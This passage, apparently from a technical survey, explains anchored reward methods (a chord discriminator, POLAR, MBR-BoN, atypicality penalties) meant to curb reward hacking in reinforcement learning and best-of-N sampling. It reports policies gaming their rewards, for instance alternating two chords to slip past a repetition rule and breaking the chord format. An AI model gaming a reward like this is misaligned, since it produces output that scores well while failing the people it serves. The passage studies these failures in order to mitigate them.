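If a retrained discriminator is the only reward, the policy gains nothing by doing better than its exemplars. In the toy example, a blend of a learned reward and distance to exemplars could beat either one alone, given the right weight. Researchers have built similar blends for music, chat and reasoning, which differ mainly in their *anchor*, the examples the policy has to stay close to.

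### An accompanist that repeats itself

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany a live musician. As the musician plays a melody, the model has to choose a chord at every sixteenth note before it knows which note comes next. The researchers first trained it with supervised learning on about 23,000 melodies with chords, mostly from pop and folk songs. Like behavioral cloning, this gives a model little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, so they continued with reinforcement learning.

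The task reward measures how well the chords fit the melody. It averages the scores of several small networks of two kinds. The first kind converts the melody and the chords into separate lists of numbers and scores how similar the lists are, having been trained to produce similar lists when both come from the same song. The second kind estimates the probability that a melody and a chord sequence belong together rather than being paired at random. The reward is therefore learned from exemplars, not from human ratings.

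The policy exploited the reward by repeating a few simple chords that scored well. A rule penalized playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but alternating between two chords avoids it. One musician complained that an earlier system, trained with the same kind of reward, "just keeps giving me the same two chords". A small KL penalty during training did not prevent the repetition.

### A discriminator for chords

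Wu and colleagues added a discriminator, D, that learns to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs. The policy receives Ho and Ermon's reward, −log(1 − D), weighted equally with the task reward. The old exploit of repeating two chords for a whole song now loses points because it is easy to recognize as artificial. The task reward still penalizes a realistic progression that ignores the melody.

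The discriminator receives only the chords. When the researchers also gave it the melody, the policy's chords fit the melody less well and varied less. They suspect that the discriminator had memorized particular songs, much as the robot-arm discriminators memorized the blocks' starting positions.

If a discriminator learns too fast, it gives all the policy's attempts nearly the same low score, and the policy has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore used a schedule with two phases:

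1. For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator trains once for every five policy updates.
2. After that, it trains only when its reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, is above 1.0.

A sequence earns 1.0 when the discriminator assigns it a 63% probability of being real, so in the second phase the discriminator trains only after the policy's sequences have begun to pass as real. In the reported run, it trained 40 times in the first phase and only 27 times during the remaining 800 policy updates.

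The discriminator was therefore frozen for most of the run. The language-model students in the previous section exploited a frozen discriminator, but here a successful exploit would raise the score above the threshold and restart the discriminator's training. Small exploits can still persist, because a perfect match with real music scores 0.69 and the policy can gain another 0.31 before training restarts.

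### Results in simulation and with musicians

In the table, harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord. Diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns in a model's output. The unfamiliar songs come from a collection the researchers left out of training.

| | Harmony | Diversity | Harmony, unfamiliar songs | Diversity, unfamiliar songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
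| Supervised learning only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator brought diversity close to that of real songs. The gain in harmony is less certain because it is about as large as the variation between training runs with the discriminator. The diversity score has to be read together with harmony because wrong chords also count as variety, which is probably why the supervised model appears more varied than real music.

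Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456, which is worse than with no discriminator, and did not increase diversity. Doubling the task reward's weight changed almost nothing.

The reward also includes a few hand-written rules, such as the one against repeated chords. Without them, the policy exploited both the task reward and the discriminator by writing sequences that broke the required format for starting and holding a chord. The discriminator's failure to prevent this is surprising, because real songs never break this format. Restoring only the format rule made the sequences valid again, with a harmony of 0.488 and a diversity of 25.1.

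Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without knowing which was which. On average they rated the new system highest for how quickly it adapted, how much control they felt, and how well the harmony matched. Its lead over the earlier reinforcement learning system was statistically significant for adaptation and control, but not for harmony. The simulations isolate the effect of the discriminator, but this study doesn't, because the earlier system had also trained on fewer songs and without a bonus for varied output.

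### A reward model that compares answers with a reference

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a reward model that combines the two targets in a single network. POLAR takes a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and scores the candidate higher the more likely it is to come from the same policy as the reference.

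POLAR's pretraining needs no human labels. For each opening passage, one language model writes two continuations and a different model writes one. The first model's first continuation serves as the reference. The Bradley-Terry loss trains POLAR to score the first model's second continuation above the other model's. Dou and colleagues used 184 language models, including 78 intermediate versions of one of them, and 3.6 trillion tokens of text. Training the larger version of POLAR, with 7 billion parameters, took 912 GPUs about a week.

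This trains POLAR to score style as well as quality. Suppose one model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" 90% of the time and "four" otherwise, and another model does the opposite. If the reference is "4", the loss is lowest when "4" scores 2.1 points more than "four", although both are correct.

Fine-tuning on human rankings then teaches POLAR which differences matter. Annotators ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer served as the reference, and POLAR learned to score the second-best above the worst. In a test of predicting which answers people prefer, the smaller POLAR model (1.8 billion parameters) was right 74.0% of the time after both stages and 66.3% after pretraining alone. An ordinary reward model with 27 billion parameters was right 72.4% of the time. Similarity between text embeddings, with neither stage of POLAR's training, was right 65.5% of the time.

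Dou and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 1.25 million prompts with reference answers from GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models. The table gives averages over 20 benchmarks. The ordinary reward model is the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM, the best of the five they compared with POLAR.

| Policy | Before | Fine-tuning on the references | Ordinary reward model | POLAR, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
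| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 56.4 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | – | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 54.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

POLAR had an advantage here because it could use answers from stronger models. WorldPM could in principle use them too, but ordinary reward models worked better without a reference, probably because they had not been trained with one. In a fairer comparison, several 7B reward models were trained on the same human rankings. With InternLM3 as the policy, the average was 59.7 without references, 60.8 with references, and 63.2 with both references and pretraining. References alone therefore added 1.1 points, and pretraining added another 2.4.

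### Choosing a typical answer with a high reward

Best-of-N sampling can use an anchor too. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025) propose MBR-BoN, which picks the answer y with the highest value of

R(y) + β · (average of U(y, y′) over all N answers y′)

R is the learned reward, and U is the similarity of two answers' embeddings, which equals 1 for identical answers. With β = 0, this is ordinary best-of-N. With a very large β, it becomes minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method from machine translation that picks the most typical candidate. Jinnai and colleagues prove that the most typical candidate also has the lowest optimal transport cost to the whole sample.

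Suppose a model writes four answers, A, B, C and D. The similarity is 0.8 between A and B, 0.9 between A and C, and 0.7 between B and C. D has a similarity of only 0.2 to each of the others.

| Answer | Reward | Average similarity | Total, β = 0 | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.5 | 1.225 | 7.75 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.675 | 0.7 | 1.375 | 7.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.700 | 0.6 | 1.300 | 7.60 |
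| D | 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.9 | 1.300 | 4.90 |

Ordinary best-of-N picks D. With β = 1, the method picks B, which has the highest reward of the similar answers. With β = 10, it picks A, which is the most typical answer but has the lowest reward.

The similarity term favors responses close to the model's own typical output rather than an expert's, so the method needs no reference answers. But the term can't teach the model anything it doesn't already do, and a KL penalty has the same limitation. When Jinnai and colleagues tried KL divergence in place of similarity, the method barely improved on best-of-N.

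Experiments with MBR-BoN used three proxy reward models and a stronger reward model as the true reward. MBR-BoN beat best-of-N and minimum Bayes risk decoding in most settings. The proxies agreed only loosely with the true reward (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40). For another pair of reward models, with a correlation of 0.66, the closeness term had little or no benefit.

The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20, partly because the reward models use different scales. The researchers chose β by checking the true reward on a development set, and found that ten development prompts were enough to beat best-of-N. A developer would still need a trustworthy judge for the responses to those prompts.

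*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) explains why an anchor helps. It shows that, for a version of the method that uses a KL penalty and chooses answers at random, maximizing reward minus the penalty is the same as maximizing reward under the worst error the reward model could have made, within a limit. The limit is looser for rare answers. With a penalty weight of 1, it allows an error of up to 4.6 points on an answer that the model gives 1% of the time, but only 0.7 on one that it gives half the time. A rare answer therefore needs a much higher reward than a common one to be favored.

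Replacing similarity with a simple term based on the length of the answer worked at least as well. Perhaps many of the answers that the similarity term had blocked were unusually long or short.

### What each anchor blocks and what it costs

MBR-BoN rejects D in the worked example, which is right if D is nonsense that the reward model overrates, but it would also reject D if D were the only correct answer of the four. Anchoring to the model's own output also can't block a fault that most of the samples share. If most of them flatter the user, a flattering answer is typical and gets the bonus.

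POLAR can correct common faults, because its reference comes from outside the policy. But it charges a high price for different wording. Dou and colleagues published these scores for answers to the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry":

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.7 |
| Correct, in different words | −1.3 |
| Correct, after spelling out the word | −6.5 |
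| Wrong, in the reference's words | −9.5 |

Every correct answer with sound reasoning still scored higher than every wrong one. Good and bad answers scored closer together when Dou and colleagues asked for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. A good summary with a different joke scored −6.9. A near-copy of the reference that replaced the spice and sandworms with magic and dark wizards scored −7.7, and an exact copy scored 0.5. Reinforcement learning on these scores would favor copying the reference's joke far more than getting the plot right. Dou and colleagues suggest that several references per prompt would help, though collecting them costs more.

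The music discriminator is less restrictive in this respect. It compares the policy with a whole collection of songs, so a progression doesn't have to resemble any particular song. It should still penalize progressions unlike any in the collection, even if a jazz musician would enjoy them. The experiments measured how varied the chords were, but not how many good and original progressions the discriminator discouraged.

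The exemplars can also be worse than what the policy already writes. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model to write peer reviews of scientific papers and another to write the authors' replies. The reward was the POLAR score against a human-written text, plus rule-based checks of format, searches and citations. Annotators compared each model's texts with the human-written ones.

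| Model | POLAR score, reviews | Preferred to human review | POLAR score, replies | Preferred to human reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.4 | 80% | −2.2 | 70% |
| After training | −0.9 | 85% | −0.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | −2.0 | 90% | −1.7 | 55% |

Annotators already preferred the untrained model's reviews to the human ones in 80% of comparisons, so the POLAR term pulled the model toward texts the annotators liked less. The trained model still improved slightly, perhaps because of the other rewards. GPT-5.2's reviews were the most popular, although they were less like the human reviews than the trained model's were. The win rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests there were only about 20 comparisons per model, so the small differences are weak evidence.

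### Tests under stronger optimization

None of the three reinforcement learning systems has been trained until quality fell. Wu and colleagues stopped after 1,000 policy updates. Dou and colleagues made one pass over their prompts, or about 1,200 updates. In the peer-review study, the POLAR score was still rising after about 800 steps, and annotators judged only the final model.

The evidence is better for best-of-N. Jinnai and colleagues tracked the true reward up to N = 128. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, went up to N = 512 with a similar method. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on a language model's ordinary answers to grade-school math problems. The network predicts less accurately on unusual answers, so they used its error as a measure of how atypical an answer is and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward.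 The table shows accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

| Score used to pick the answer | Grade-school math | Harder math | Difficult reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus atypicality | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Lowest atypicality, ignoring the reward | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The combination reduced the decline on all three sets of problems but did not eliminate it. It was the best method only on grade-school math. On the other two sets, picking the most typical answer worked better than any method that used the reward, so using the reward made results worse. When a reward is bad enough, combining it with an anchor can work worse than using the anchor alone.

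The weight also mattered on grade-school math, where a weak atypicality penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by only about 1 point and a strong one raised it by almost 10. Best-of-512 is still modest optimization, at a KL divergence of 5.2 nats, about half of what Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-60,000.

Yu and colleagues think Huang and colleagues' chi-squared method penalizes good but unusual answers too heavily. Their own penalty applies to each answer separately rather than to the whole distribution of answers, but it also lowers the scores of correct answers that look atypical. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a simpler way to keep best-of-N close to the starting policy, with a theoretical guarantee that the win rate does not fall as N grows.
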